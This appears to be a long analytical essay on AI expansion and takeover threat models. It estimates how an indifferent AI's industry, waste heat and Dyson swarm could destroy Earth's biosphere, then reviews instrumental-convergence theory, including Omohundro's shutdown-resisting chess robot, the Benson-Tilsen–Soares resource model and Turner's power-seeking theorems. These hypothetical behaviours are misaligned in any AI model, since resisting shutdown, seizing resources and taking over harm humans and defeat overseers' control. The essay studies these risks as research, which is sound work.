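*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) describes a civilisation whose energy use grows at a constant rate until it needs all of Earth's sunlight, then all of the Sun's output, and finally new stars faster than any craft can reach them. By Ord's figures, humanity uses about 12 trillion watts. At 2% growth a year, its energy use would match Earth's sunlight in about 500 years and the Sun's output in about 1,600. Growth at a constant rate could not last after that, because the volume that machines can reach increases at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than growth at any constant percentage.

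### Objections from engineering

Armstrong and Sandberg thought their assumptions about rockets and dust were the weakest part of their design. They assumed their fission engine would turn 90% of the theoretically available energy into thrust, a figure they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. They also assumed exhaust speeds of about 4% of light speed for fission and 8.4% for fusion, while Bailer-Jones describes a fission design that reaches 1.7% and a fusion design that reaches 3.3%. With the lower figures, the rocket equation allows a 35-tonne fission probe to stop from about 23% of light speed and a 15-tonne fusion probe from about 41%. Stopping from the speeds Armstrong and Sandberg planned would take probes weighing billions of tonnes. Slower launches would cut the number of reachable galaxies by a factor of ten or so. Better engines may be possible, but nobody has built even the ones Bailer-Jones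 describes.

Armstrong and Sandberg also did not design the launcher in detail. A probe would have to accelerate at nearly 10,000 times Earth's gravity to reach half the speed of light, even on a track as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) investigates whether pulsars, the rapidly spinning remnants of dead stars, could accelerate electrically charged probes instead.

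Lasers are the main alternative to rockets. According to *Project Setu* (2026), a 100-gigawatt laser array could push a two-gram probe to 20% of light speed, although aiming the beam less than a millimetre off could tip the sail out of it. Today's most powerful lasers that can run for long periods produce about one megawatt, a hundred-thousandth of the array's power. Heavier probes would be slower. In *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*, Eubanks (2026) notes that a laser able to bring 3.6 grams to 20% of light speed would bring a kilogram to only 4.9%. By the same rule, a 30-gram replicator would reach about 12%, and it would have no fuel to stop at its destination.

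#### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg warned that if large dust grains were ten times as common as they assumed, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group. But their formula gives a less pessimistic result for nearby galaxies. At ten times the density, reaching a galaxy at a tenth of the maximum distance would take about 30 probes, while reaching one at the maximum distance would take hundreds of trillions.

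The assumption that only one square centimetre of the probe faces forwards is harder to accept. A 35-tonne rod of solid uranium that thin would be 18 kilometres long. A real fission probe would be wider and hit far more dust, so it would need a shield. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a craft from most grains at up to 10% of light speed. Nobody has tested this experimentally, and the probes in *Eternity in six hours* travel at least five times that speed.

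Dust is also much denser inside galaxies than between them. Armstrong and Sandberg accepted that launching straight from the Sun might not work, and suggested building launch sites several thousand light-years outside the Milky Way. Machines would first have to travel to those sites at lower speeds.

#### Wear and copying errors

A direct flight to a distant galaxy would last billions of years, whereas Voyager 1 will stop working after about half a century. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that an inactive probe could wait almost indefinitely, but some of the fuel in their designs would decay during the trip. Half of any uranium-235 decays every 700 million years. Reaching a galaxy 2 billion light-years away at half the speed of light would take at least 4 billion years, and more than 95% of the uranium-235 would be gone by then. Their fusion engine burns tritium, half of which decays in about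 12 years. Deuterium and helium-3, the fuel in a 1970s starship design called Daedalus, would last.

Shorter hops would avoid most of this. Ord points out that neighbouring galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, so probes that stopped to build new ones would need to survive for only millions of years at a time. But crossing billions of light-years this way could take a thousand or more generations of machines, and mistakes could build up as copies made further copies. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which uses direct flights, needs only two or three generations to reach nearly every star. A replicator could carry several copies of its instructions and compare them before building anything, which should catch most errors. This check would help less if the machines' AI kept learning and its goals changed as a result.

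No one knows how hard it would be to build a self-replicating machine. Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replication, argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that humanity could have the technology soon, and that even a simple nuclear reactor could be made from material on the Moon. No one has demonstrated a machine that can mine raw rock and build a complete copy of itself, including its computer chips. If such machines turned out to be impossible, expansion on this scale would be too.

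#### Losing contact

An AI could not stay in control of everything it sent out, because the expansion of space would carry some settlements out of range before they could report back. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist Olson (2022) shows that if machines spread at speed *v*, only a fraction 1/(1 + *v*/*c*)³ of the region they finally settle can ever send a signal home. That fraction is half at 26% of light speed, about 30% at 50%, and an eighth close to the speed of light.

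Olson points out that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing from settlements that could never send anything back. Such a system would have a reason to stop expanding. An AI that wanted the same thing done everywhere would not have that reason, but it would have to trust distant copies of itself to keep the same goal for billions of years.

### Possible and likely

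Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that physics allows their plan and that a civilisation with the energy of a star could easily power it. They did not predict that anyone would carry it out. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) treat the highest practical speed and the chance that a civilisation like ours ever expands as separate unknowns. A civilisation with fast spacecraft might choose to stay at home, or it might die out before using them.

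Engineering can narrow down the first unknown. For a misaligned AI, the second depends mostly on what the AI wants and whether it stays in control for long enough, though its patience would matter too. Bailer-Jones mentions that a fission rocket might, on optimistic assumptions, reach Proxima Centauri in about a thousand years. A machine willing to spend that long on each step could cross the Milky Way in tens of millions of years without any of the faster engines.

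Expansion within the solar system requires the fewest untested steps. Spacecraft have already visited every planet, and an AI could collect up to 2 billion times as much sunlight as Earth receives. It would still need factories in space that could build more factories.

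## Physical estimates: what expansion would do to life on Earth

An AI expanding into space would have to start on Earth, where all existing mines, factories and power stations are. Even if harming living things was not its goal, it could do them enormous damage before any probe reached another star. Its industry could make the planet too hot, block sunlight, use living matter as fuel, or dig up the ground that life depends on.

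### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A power station that burns fuel or splits atoms therefore warms the planet slightly, in addition to any warming from its carbon dioxide. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so the temperature rises until outgoing heat matches incoming heat.

The astronomers Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to estimate how much warming an industry would cause. Their formula can be written as

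Δ*T* = *T*₀ [(1 + *Q*/*P*)^(1/4) − 1]

where *T*₀ is Earth's average temperature now (288 K, or 15°C), *Q* is the waste heat and *P* is the sunlight that Earth absorbs. The fourth root appears because radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature. Averaged over the whole surface, Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre. If industry added 1% to that, the warming would be 288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or about 0.7°C.

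Human industry now gives off about 0.04 watts per square metre, so it would have to grow sixtyfold to reach 1%. Balbi and Lingam also discuss three more dangerous levels of warming. The last column below shows how soon warming would reach each level if an AI started from today's energy use and doubled it every year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Warming | Possible effect | Extra heat (share of absorbed sunlight) | Compared with today's waste heat | Years of doubling |
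|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | About as much as the last 30 years of global warming | 1% | 60 times | 6 |
| 6°C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 500 times | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 1,100 times | 10 |
| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its water to space | 72% | 4,300 times | 12 |

These figures probably understate the warming, because the formula leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to it. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C.

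Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they warm the planet only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. But they can supply only a limited amount of power. Covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27°C and leave no light for plants.

An AI could offset some of its waste heat by shading the planet, and Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles and sunshades in space. The shading would harm plants by reducing the light they receive. Offsetting waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would require cutting incoming sunlight by 10%.

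*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* defines the "Kelvin limit" as the point where waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C. Balbi and Lingam's formula puts this limit at waste heat equal to 1.8 times the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun. That is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that used a billionth of that output on Earth would boil the oceans.

### Why large-scale computing would leave Earth

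Earth doesn't have enough fuel to match the Sun's output for long. Drescher (2026) calculates in *Welfare Biology and AI* that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. Using all the uranium and thorium in the continents would add roughly another half day's worth.

Heat is a more immediate reason to move. In space, an AI could add radiators whenever it added computers, but Earth's surface area is fixed. Computers could also run colder in space. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. An ideal computer at 30 K could therefore do ten times as much with the same energy as one at 300 K, but it would need 10,000 times the radiator area to radiate the same amount of heat.

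*Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilisation short of energy would build large, cold structures far from its star, despite the extra material they need. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, expects warmer structures, which need less. Either way, the AI would have little reason to keep most of its computers on a planet.

Moving them would not necessarily save Earth. The AI would still need industry on Earth to build its first factories in space, and machines can work at temperatures that would kill every large animal. The heat limits in the table therefore apply only to an AI that wants Earth to stay habitable. Once its industry was in space, the AI could also collect sunlight before it reached Earth.

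### Living matter and rock

An AI could burn living matter for energy. All living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to the BioNumbers database, which cites Bar-On, Phillips and Milo's *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018). Resilience's *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low* estimates that 1,000 billion tonnes of living carbon hold about 35 zettajoules of chemical energy. At that rate, everything alive today holds about 19 zettajoules, or 1.9 × 10²² joules.

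Burning all of Earth's plant life would meet humanity's present energy needs for about 30 years, but the sunlight striking Earth delivers as much energy in 30 hours. An AI might burn forests early on, while short of power, but once it had a large solar industry, the energy in plants would hardly be worth collecting. The University of Georgia's *Continued destruction of Earth's plant life places humankind in jeopardy* reports that humans have already used up or cleared almost half of all plant life over 2,000 years.

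Living things would also be a poor source of material. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) estimates that the thin layer of air, water and soil where life exists makes up less than a thousandth of Earth's mass, so nearly all the material an AI would want to mine is underneath. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that had finished mining Mercury might mine Earth next.

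Taking Earth apart would be slow, but life on the surface would be gone almost from the start. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, and the planet would have to lose the resulting heat. The method that gave 14,000 years for Mercury at 700°C gives about 270,000 years for Earth at the same temperature, or about 1,000 years at 3,700°C.

### Losing the sunlight

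A Dyson swarm could end most life on Earth just by blocking sunlight. Drescher estimates that under Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan to build one, the sunlight reaching Earth would be essentially unchanged through year 27 and a few per cent weaker by year 28. Most of the loss would come in the last two or three years.

Balbi and Lingam's formula also applies to cooling. If sunlight fell by 7%, Earth would cool by about 5°C, to roughly ice-age temperatures. The swarm would block that much sunlight about two years before it was finished.

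Armstrong and Sandberg gave the swarm as much collecting area as the whole sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. But real collectors would sometimes shade each other. Wright considers a swarm in random orbits, which would capture a share of the sunlight equal to

1 − e^(−*A*/4π*R*²)

where *A* is the total area of the collectors and *R* is their distance from the Sun. If *A* equals the area of the sphere, they capture 63% and let 37% through. With no other source of warmth, Earth would then average about −49°C.

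The swarm itself could be another source of warmth, because it would have to release the energy it captured, almost all of it as infrared radiation. If a complete swarm radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive nearly as much energy as it does now, and its average temperature would be around 5°C by a simple estimate. But the sky would be dark, and plants can't live on this kind of infrared. Forests and ocean plankton would die, followed by nearly everything that eats them.

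Earth would freeze if the AI sent the Sun's energy elsewhere, for example to cold radiators in the outer solar system. Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. The planet's interior supplies about a ten-thousandth as much heat as the Sun, according to *The Physics of Sustainability*. Because absolute temperature varies with the fourth root of the heat supplied, the surface would eventually cool to about a tenth of its present absolute temperature, or −245°C, which is well below the temperature at which air freezes solid.

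### Leaving a gap for Earth

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave Earth this light with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He argues that the smallness of the share is no reason to expect an indifferent AI to give it up.

The figure is easy to check. If *r* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun, Earth intercepts a share of sunlight equal to

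π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6,371 km / 299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

But a gap in the swarm would have to cover a much larger share of the sphere. Light reaches Earth from every part of the Sun's disc, which is 109 times as wide as Earth. For people on Earth to see the whole Sun through a gap at Mercury's distance, the gap would need a radius of

0.61 × (radius of the Sun) + 0.39 × (radius of Earth) ≈ 429,000 km

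because Mercury's orbit is about 39% of the way from the Sun to Earth. That is a little more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. The gap would cover 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere and would have to follow Earth around the Sun. A permanent gap would have to be a band all the way round, covering about 0.7%.

Drescher gives much smaller figures for both, because the calculation treats the Sun as a point.

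| Type of gap at Mercury's distance | Sun as a point (Drescher) | Sun as a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with Earth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Permanent band | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |

The size of the gap would greatly affect life on Earth. Through the smaller gap, only a tiny part of the Sun would be visible from Earth, which would receive about a thirty-thousandth of its normal sunlight.

Most of the light that passed through the larger gap would miss Earth, and more collectors farther out could catch it, so the gap doesn't have to waste 30,000 times as much energy. The AI would have to give up only the light that hits Earth, so Yudkowsky's figure is right as a minimum. Without the extra collectors, the AI would lose 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output with a moving gap, or 0.7% with a permanent one.

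A permanent band would be hard to keep clear in any case. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice, unless it lies within that plane, so collectors in ordinary orbits would keep passing through the band. The pressure of sunlight could hold them outside it, but only if they weighed no more than a gram or two per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh nearly 4 kilograms per square metre.

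The collectors could instead turn edge-on, or steer aside, whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun. They would already need some traffic control, since only a limited number of belts can fit into a swarm without crossing (Centauri Dreams, *Megastructures*, 2025). Drescher points out that Earth's daylight would then depend on maintenance. Broken collectors could drift between Earth and the Sun, and the AI would have to keep removing them.

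The AI could keep Earth lit in other ways. A commenter mentioned in the online discussion *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* suggests that an AI willing to spare Earth could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources. The AI could also build its swarm beyond Earth's orbit, where it wouldn't need to leave a gap, but it would then have to stop the collectors from radiating heat inwards. A complete swarm of ordinary black collectors at twice Earth's distance from the Sun would more than double the heat that Earth absorbs.

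### The cost of waiting

Keeping Earth habitable could also slow an AI down, because it would have to limit its industry on Earth and take more care in space. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping humans alive would delay expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose more from this delay than from any other part of sparing people. Preserving Earth as a whole would require the AI to give up more, but in his view still probably less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

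Greenblatt doesn't show how he arrived at these times, but his conclusion about resources holds even if the times are somewhat too short. Ord estimates that one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, so a five-year delay would put only a billionth of it out of reach.

Suppose an AI limited its waste heat on Earth to 1% of absorbed sunlight instead of growing until the oceans boiled. It would have about 180 times less industry on Earth with which to start its expansion. If its industry in space also started 180 times smaller, it would need seven or eight extra doublings to catch up. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm doubles about every six months, so by this rough calculation the delay would be about four years. The real delay would probably be shorter, because their plan starts with just one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.

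How much the AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight depends on how far it intends to expand. The table compares that loss with the loss from delaying expansion, using Ord's figures for starlight and assuming that the Sun will shine for another 5 billion years.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's remaining energy | Share of what it could reach in the universe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, permanently | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
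| One month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An AI that stayed in the solar system would lose about as much by permanently giving up the sunlight that falls on Earth as by waiting two years. An AI that planned to settle every galaxy within reach would lose less by giving up that light than by waiting a trillionth of a second, so it would care much more about avoiding delay than about keeping the light.

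If an impatient AI valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by almost 1%. Greenblatt also describes an industrial race between several AIs that can't coordinate, in which an AI that slowed down to protect humans might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others. Whether an AI would accept even a very small loss to protect humans depends on its goals.

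### Three levels of sparing

"Sparing Earth" can mean preserving the whole biosphere, keeping humans alive in shelters, or keeping only copies of their minds. Greenblatt ranks these from most to least resource-intensive.

| What the AI preserves | What it has to provide | What it can still destroy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole biosphere | About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, with limits on heat and mining | Other planets |
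| Humans in shelters | Food, air, water and a safe temperature | Forests, oceans and wild animals |
| Stored or simulated minds | Computer memory, plus power if the minds are running | Every living body on Earth |

Preserving the whole biosphere would take much more sunlight than living things capture. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that wild plants, crops, ocean plankton and solar panels together use only about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface. The other 99.5% keeps the planet warm and drives the wind and rain, so an AI couldn't take it all and leave the biosphere intact.

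People in shelters could live on far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and Yudkowsky puts the total for all of humanity at 800 billion watts. Growing food would take more, because crops turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food. Feeding everyone from crops grown under lamps would take something like 80 trillion watts, which is still only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

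An AI might therefore keep everyone alive while destroying nearly all other life. Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps humans in a shelter. Someone who cared only about human survival might count this as a narrow escape. For whales, insects and forests, it would be as bad as human extinction and much worse than a nuclear war.

Copying people's minds into computers could take an even smaller share of the AI's eventual resources. Greenblatt suggests about a trillionth, or less. The AI would lose a trillionth by waiting just under two days. Nobody knows how to copy a human mind, and philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person. Greenblatt counts the copying as death if the person did not consent to it and would not have accepted it on reflection.

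### Whether nature would outlive humanity

Some people take comfort in the thought that nature would recover if humans wiped themselves out, and evidence from past extinctions supports this for a nuclear war. People discussing AI often reply that nature would not outlive humanity if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, because the AI would remain and compete with living things for sunlight and materials.

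The physics supports the reply if an indifferent AI keeps growing. Heat from industry on Earth could make the planet uninhabitable for large animals once energy use reached about 1,000 times today's level. A finished swarm would end photosynthesis unless the AI deliberately let light through. Either could happen even if the AI had no use for living things, and life couldn't recover while the heat or darkness lasted.

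The reply is much weaker for an AI that stops growing. If its industry levelled off at ten times humanity's present energy use, the waste heat would warm Earth by only about 0.1°C. The AI might still pollute and clear land, but large parts of the living world could survive and even spread into abandoned farms and cities.

Whether other species survive also depends on why the AI kills humans. It might do so because people could switch it off or build a rival, which would give it no reason to destroy trees or whales. But if humans died because the AI was boiling the oceans or blocking the Sun, the same process would kill most other species.

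Even in the worst of these cases, different forms of life would disappear at different times. Forests might stand for decades after the last human died, or for thousands of years if overheating slowed the dismantling of Mercury. Some microbes deep in rock live on chemical energy and don't need sunlight, so they might survive beneath a frozen surface for a very long time, until the AI started mining the rock around them.

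## Theory: why many goals favour taking resources, and how far the argument reaches

An AI would boil the oceans or surround the Sun only if it kept growing, and that would depend on its goals. Nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have, so researchers studying instrumental convergence look for things that would help with almost any goal. Control over matter and energy is the most obvious one.

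### The informal argument

Omohundro illustrated the argument with a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. More computers would help it find better moves, so it has a reason to break into other machines. Both aims follow from its goal of playing chess and its ability to plan, even though nobody gave it either aim.

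The argument assumes that an advanced AI would pursue its goals consistently. Omohundro defended this assumption with an example from economics. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. It would eventually act as though it gave every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility.

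Bostrom argued that an AI with good enough technology could turn the same matter and energy into computers, backup systems or defences, and that such projects could easily use more than one planet. He was answering the objection that people pile up wealth largely for social reasons, so a machine with no rivals might stop at a modest amount. Expansion would also take few resources to start, because one successful self-replicating probe could be enough.

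Wanting more resources doesn't always mean taking them from someone. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's argument, lists trade alongside theft and murder as ways for an AI to get what others have. It also predicts that AI systems will look for better ways to use existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy.

### A universe divided into regions

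*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a stock of resources. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may change the region, use up resources or produce new ones.

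When the agent stops, its score is the sum of how much it values the final state of each region:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the final state of region 1, and *U*₁ is the value the agent puts on that state. The agent always chooses a plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same amount to the total whatever happens there.

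Suppose humans live in one of the regions and the agent is indifferent to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to know when the agent would leave that region alone. They defined a "cheap lunch" as a way of using a region that gives back everything it needs and yields something extra. Solar panels are their example, since making them takes energy but they eventually collect more. Under their main theorem, every best plan takes resources from the human region if:

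- the agent is indifferent to the region;
- the region offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can spare whatever it takes to get started;
- the extra resources would let the agent reach a higher score in the other regions than it could without them.

In the proof, the human region adds the same amount to the agent's score whatever happens there, so only the other regions matter. The agent does better in those regions with the extra resources, so any plan that leaves humans alone must score lower.

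If the agent has no use for the extra resources, only a weaker theorem applies, under which at least one of the best plans takes resources from the human region, provided that doing so uses nothing the agent needs elsewhere. Another plan that leaves the region alone may serve the agent's goal just as well.

#### A small example

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated the theorem with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1.

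Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts with four 0s, and it has no energy. The human region has four bits in a pattern that matters only to humans. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits for the energy to change the other two to 1s. If it burns the human region instead, it can change all four of its own bits to 1s.

The example could also include a distant star with ten bits that the agent can burn after using one unit of energy to reach it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represented space travel in the same way, with a region that the agent can affect only after using resources to get there.

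| Agent's own region | Starting energy | Distant star | Most 1s if it leaves humans alone | Most 1s if it uses the human region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 0s | 0 | None | 2 | 4 |
| Four 0s | 0 | Ten bits | 3 | 4 |
| Four 0s | 1 | Ten bits | 4 | 4 |
| Twenty 0s | 1 | Ten bits | 15 | 17 |

In the second row, the star has more than enough energy for everything the agent wants, but the agent needs one unit of energy to reach it. The agent does better to get that unit by burning a human bit than by burning one of its own. A real AI would face a similar choice if it had to build its first spacecraft from Earth's resources.

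In the third row, the agent starts with enough energy to travel. The star can then supply all its needs, so it has no reason either to touch the human region or to avoid it. In the last row, the agent has a bigger project and burns everything it can reach.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used this reasoning against the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. They argued that plentiful energy elsewhere doesn't protect Earth, because an AI could take Earth's energy as well. Earth would be safe from an indifferent AI only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They doubted this, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

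They gave a similar answer to people who expect intelligent machines to cooperate because trade is useful. In their model, the agent trades while trade is the best way to get what it wants, and stops once it is strong enough to gain more by force.

#### An agent that cares a little

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also considered an agent that is not completely indifferent to what happens in the human region. Let Δ be the most that events there can change the agent's score. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if using them elsewhere would raise the score by more than Δ.

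In the first row of the table, using the human region raises the score by 2. A bonus of 1 for leaving the region untouched would not protect it, but a bonus of 3 would. The bonus needed therefore depends on how much the agent would gain from using the region. For an AI with a whole galaxy to work with, Earth's resources might add so little that even a very slight preference for leaving Earth untouched would protect it, though an AI might not have even that.

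#### What the model leaves out

The agent in this model knows exactly what each action will do and always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that no real system could do this. They still expected a powerful system to strip the same regions of resources if it came close to maximising its score and could work out how.

The model also represents human resistance only as resources the agent must spend. If the agent had to spend five units of energy fighting humans to gain four, the human region would not be a "cheap lunch" and the theorem would not apply. The theorem is therefore most relevant to an AI that humans can no longer stop.

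The model also makes the less obvious assumption that only the final state counts, so its agent would wait a billion years for one extra bit. An agent this patient is well suited to space travel, but a real AI might be less patient.

### Counting the goals that favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to calculate how many goals would make seeking power worthwhile. It used a standard model from AI research, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent's current state and chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward for being there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

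The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the reward in the next state counts. As γ approaches 1, the agent's choices depend almost entirely on its average reward over the long run.

Turner and colleagues kept the states fixed and rearranged the rewards among them, calling each rearrangement a permutation. They say that optimal agents "tend" to take an action if most permutations of every reward function favour it.

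Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or continue. If it continues, it chooses one of three end states, A, B or C, and stays there forever. The four possible outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any order. There are 24 possible orders, and in each one a patient agent chooses the outcome with reward 4.

| Where the 4 is | Number of orders | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Shut down |
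| A, B or C | 18 | Continue |

So three-quarters of the permutations favour staying on. With *n* end states besides shutdown, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% when *n* is 99. The general theorem allows for ties and is weaker. It guarantees only that, for any reward function, at least as many permutations favour another end state as favour shutdown.

The result depends on patience. Suppose the reward for every state, including the junction where the agent chooses between A, B and C, is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that continuing is best is then

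(1 − γ)/2 + γ*n*/(*n* + 1)

With three end states, this is 50% for an agent that looks only one step ahead, because it gains nothing from having more choices later. It rises to 62.5% when γ is one half, and to close to 75% for a very patient agent.

#### A definition of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they average the best result an agent could get from a state over many reward functions:

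POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V** is the total discounted reward under an optimal policy, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

With random rewards between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three, because it offers a choice of three futures.

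Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other end states. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's real score.

Moving to a more powerful position is not always the best choice, though. In another of their examples, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to a power of 2/3, but the move to the less powerful position is optimal twice as often, because for most goals the more powerful position is a detour.

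#### Later versions of the theorem

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Real AI systems rarely have optimal policies, and most real tasks involve facts that the system can't observe. The researchers only conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further results. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency to seek power holds for a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect towards different goals. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learned one of the goals that fit its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also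 notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not try to maximise reward, so a theorem about the best way to get reward may have little bearing on them.

### From shutdown to other stars

The region model applies to other stars as easily as to Earth. An indifferent agent will use a star if it can spare the resources for the journey, the star yields more resources than the journey consumes, and the agent has a use for the surplus. All three conditions could hold for billions of stars.

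Turner and colleagues' theorem is harder to apply to whether an AI would leave Earth, because the answer depends on which end states count as different, and the theorem doesn't specify this. If an AI could reach 10 different end states on Earth and 990 elsewhere, 99% of permutations would favour leaving. But if the AI regarded all lifeless stars as alike, there would be 10 end states on Earth and only one in space, and 91% of permutations would favour staying.

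Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the same problem with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. Once an agent enters this network, it can never leave. Dreamland has more end states than the outside world, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning most agents should enter it. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that the dreams are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

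The best reply is that Dreamland needs no resources in the model but would need them in reality. Counting sheep takes electricity and working computers, and an AI that wanted to do it for as long as possible would have to protect both. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that all digital activity depends on physical equipment. On this reply, resources are still useful, but the argument relies on physics instead of counting states.

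A preference for keeping options open gives an AI a strong reason to protect itself and its ability to build spacecraft, but only a weak reason to launch them soon. An AI that stays on Earth for now can still leave later, and galaxies move out of reach so slowly that it loses few options by waiting. Rivals could strengthen the reason to launch soon, because they might reach the nearest stars first.

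### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that people who worry about AI often run together three claims about power. He uses money to show how different they are.

| Claim | The same claim about money |
|---|---|
| Power would help many agents achieve their goals | Money would help Thorstad do many things |
| Many agents would pursue power | Thorstad hopes to be paid every month |
| Many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree | Thorstad would rob a bank if he could get away with it |

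The last claim doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad has uses for more money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about human losses that they would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power.

A defender of the argument can reply that Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values, which an indifferent agent lacks. In the region model, the agent takes everything from the human region, even without any special desire for power, because nothing in its score counts against doing so.

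The disagreement is then about how likely such indifference is. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Nearly everyone expects some misalignment, but indifference to human survival is a much more extreme form of it. He also doubts that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions as crudely as the simple game-playing systems in the usual examples. But an AI could understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else, so this last point is weaker evidence against indifference than against mistakes.

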